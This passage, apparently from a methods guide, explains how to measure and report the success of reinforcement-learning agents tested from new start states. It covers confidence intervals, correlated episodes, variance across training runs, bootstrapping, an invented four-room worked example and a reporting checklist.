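The second test has to start the agent from the saved states, because placing it neatly at the doorway may remove the problem researchers are looking for. The robot arm that picked up one block and then failed on the next would have done very well if someone had returned it to its usual pose before each block.

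If the choice of skills is at fault, researchers can compare each skill's measured success rate from the new start with the rate the planner predicted. This shows which skills' success rates the planner overestimated and by how much.

### What does 73 out of 100 mean?

If an agent succeeds k times in n independent episodes, its observed success rate is p = k/n. A standard way to calculate a confidence interval is the Wilson formula, given in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026):

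( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. A score of 73 out of 100 gives an interval of about 64% to 81%, and AgentOWL's 100 out of 100 gives about 96% to 100%. The difference on that layout is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in the episodes.

Small tests give much wider intervals. Even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of 72%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

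The interval of 64% to 81% estimates how often the same trained network would succeed over many more episodes from the same layout. It doesn't cover other layouts or a network retrained from scratch. Running 10,000 more episodes would make the interval very narrow, but it still wouldn't cover either of these.

### Many episodes from a few starts

Testing from several starts helps, but episodes from the same start tend to have similar outcomes. The within-start correlation ρ measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between starts. It ranges from 0, when the start makes no difference, to 1, when every episode from a given start ends the same way.

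Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, give the standard correction for measurements that come in groups. With n episodes per start, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent episodes by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

With 10 starts, 100 episodes each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 50.5, so the 1,000 episodes carry as much information as about 20 independent ones. The table shows other ways to divide 1,000 episodes, assuming the same correlation and an average success rate of 73%.

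| Starts | Episodes per start | Equivalent independent episodes | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | Can't be estimated |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | ±20 points |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Running more episodes from the same starts soon stops helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains that a group of ratings with correlation ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings. Likewise, if episodes from the same start have a correlation of 0.5, each start is worth at most two independent episodes, however many are run. A single new start, like the one in AgentOWL's Private Eye test, gives no information about how much success varies between starts.

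A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Reveron-Fonseca's variance estimates for a memoryless agent on small grid maps imply a within-map correlation of about 0.45 for a single trained network.

In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, tests that ignored the grouping and treated every measurement as independent found a false difference over 45% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The same problem affects tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, and recommends reporting the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

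If the environment doesn't reset between tasks, the tasks may depend on each other. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, each job begins in the state left by earlier ones. Researchers who compare policies on it therefore have to treat a whole run of jobs as the unit of analysis or allow for the dependence between jobs within a run.

### Resampling starts and training runs

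Training the same agent again with a different random seed produces a different network, which may do better or worse from the new starts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that reporting one seed does not count as evaluation.

Reveron-Fonseca separates the sources of uncertainty with a formula that also works for starts. Suppose researchers train R networks and test each from the same K starts, with n episodes per start. The variance of the average score is

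V_run/R + V_start/K + V_both/(RK) + V_chance/(RKn)

V_run measures differences between training runs, and V_start measures how much harder some starts are than others for every network. V_both covers starts that are hard for some networks but not others, and V_chance covers luck within episodes. For the memoryless agent, with maps in place of starts, V_run was 0.0032, V_start was 0.0911, V_both was 0.0184 and V_chance was 0.1313.

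The second term doesn't shrink as R grows. With 64 maps, the 95% margin for new maps would stay above ±7 points no matter how many networks Reveron-Fonseca trained. Reducing it to ±5 would take at least 140 maps. But a comparison of two agents on the same fixed set of maps doesn't include this term. Such a comparison would need about 11 pairs of training runs to detect a 10-point difference, and 43 pairs to detect a 5-point difference.

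When the data don't suit a simple formula, researchers can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. For a comparison of two agents from the same starts, it works like this:

1. Draw R training runs from the original R with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw K starts from the original K in the same way, and use them for every run and both agents.
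3. Draw episodes with replacement within each combination of run and start.
4. Calculate the difference between the agents' average scores.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) shows that pooling all the episodes and resampling them individually, though simpler, divides the contribution of the training runs by the number of episodes per run. The full method also needs a reasonable number of runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which resamples training runs and then test items, reports that its intervals are only approximate with three runs. Resampling three runs can produce only ten different combinations.

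Ten runs can still be too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a task in which about 5% of DQN training runs went very badly. A set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these, and the results then look better and more consistent than they should. It took about 20 runs to show the real variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, intervals on two tasks were narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results.

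The spread of the results matters as well as the average. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks and found that the results were often skewed or had two peaks. A confidence interval for the average gets narrower with more runs, even if a third of them fail. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

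This is also a reason to be careful with the interquartile mean, a popular summary that averages only the middle half of the results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* cautions that it can hide rare, catastrophic failures, which probably matter to anyone deciding whether to trust an agent at a new start. It does give a more stable average, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers proposed it after finding that comparisons based on five runs per game often showed improvements that weren't real.

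### A worked test on the four-room map

All the results in this example are invented. Two kinds of agent each have five skills with the same names, one for each doorway and one for G, and both train only from S. The route agent's skills are memorised routes. The composing agent's skill for doorway e works throughout N's room, and a planner chooses the order of its skills. The researchers train each kind of agent ten times, using the same ten seeds for both.

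The researchers test the earlier claim that the agent reaches G within 40 steps on its first attempt from most cells in N's room. The shortest routes from S to G use only 10 of that room's 27 cells, so the researchers reserve the other 17, including N, for the test and tune the agents on other cells. They test all 17 rather than a sample. They also test the matching 17 cells in M's room, and the six cells in N's room that each run normally passes through.

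Moves always succeed and these agents don't act at random, so repeated episodes from the same start would be identical, and one per start is enough. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) similarly calculated the performance of its frozen policies exactly, so its intervals reflected only differences between training runs.

The training log shows that the composing agent visited all 17 cells while learning to reach doorway e, but never started an episode in any of them. The route agent visited very few of them.

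| Starts | Route agent | Composing agent |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Six cells on the usual route | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| 17 other cells in N's room | 30 of 170 | 153 of 170 |
| 17 matching cells in M's room | 0 of 170 | 0 of 170 |

The two agents would have looked equally good in a test from S or from the usual route, but they scored 18% and 90% from the other cells in N's room.

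Every run of the route agent succeeded from three cells, all next to its route. Nine runs of the composing agent succeeded from all 17 cells, and the tenth from none. Because the outcomes within each run were all the same, the composing agent's results should be counted as nine successes in ten runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. Treating its 170 outcomes as independent would give an interval that is too narrow, 85% to 94%. The interquartile mean would be 100%, because it discards the failed run.

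The researchers compare the agents using the difference within each pair of runs. The composing agent was ahead by 14 cells in each of nine pairs and behind by three in the tenth. If the agents were equally good, each difference would have been just as likely to have the opposite sign. Only four of the 1,024 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the ten differences give an average at least this far from zero, so the p-value is about 0.004.

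The researchers then test the parts of the chain separately from the 17 cells in N's room.

| Test | Route agent | Composing agent, nine runs | Composing agent, failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway skill from the new start | 30 of 170 | 153 of 153 | 17 of 17 |
| Goal skill from the saved hand-off states | 30 of 30 | 153 of 153 | 17 of 17 |
| Whole chain with the order supplied | 30 of 170 | 153 of 153 | 17 of 17 |
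| Agent chooses the order | 30 of 170 | 153 of 153 | 0 of 17 |

Both skills also work from their training starts in every run. The route agent fails because its doorway skill doesn't work away from its usual route, and telling it the correct order doesn't help. In the composing agent's failed run, the fault is in the planner, so retraining the skills wouldn't have helped. The agent's model predicted a 95% chance of success for the goal skill from these cells and only 80% for the doorway skill, so the planner chose the goal skill every time.

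These results support the claim about N's room, although one training run in ten failed completely. They don't show that planning caused the composing agent's advantage over the route agent, which had much less experience of the room. Testing a flat agent trained on the same data as the composing agent would help to show whether it did. The researchers tested each run from 23 of the room's 27 cells, and results from the other four couldn't change whether a run succeeds from most of the cells, so they don't need to allow for sampling of starts. But they would need to test more rooms to support a claim about rooms like this one, and the results from M's room are a reason not to assume that the claim holds there.

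### Reporting checklist

*Physical AI* cites work showing that robot-learning papers often report trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and types of failure inadequately. A report on new starts should include:

- the exact claim, what stayed frozen, and anything the agent learned or received after training;
- the population of starts, how the researchers chose the test starts, and when they locked them;
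- how often the agent visited each test start in training, began there, or attempted the tested goal from there;
- what differed between the training and test starts, and how the researchers measured distance;
- the success criterion, the time limit and the number of attempts allowed;
- separate counts of training runs, starts and episodes per start;
- results for each run and each start, with intervals that state which sources of uncertainty they cover;
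- results for each skill alone, for the hand-offs, and for the chain with the correct order supplied;
- the scores of the control agents, in training as well as in the test;
- how many versions, goals and comparisons the researchers tried.
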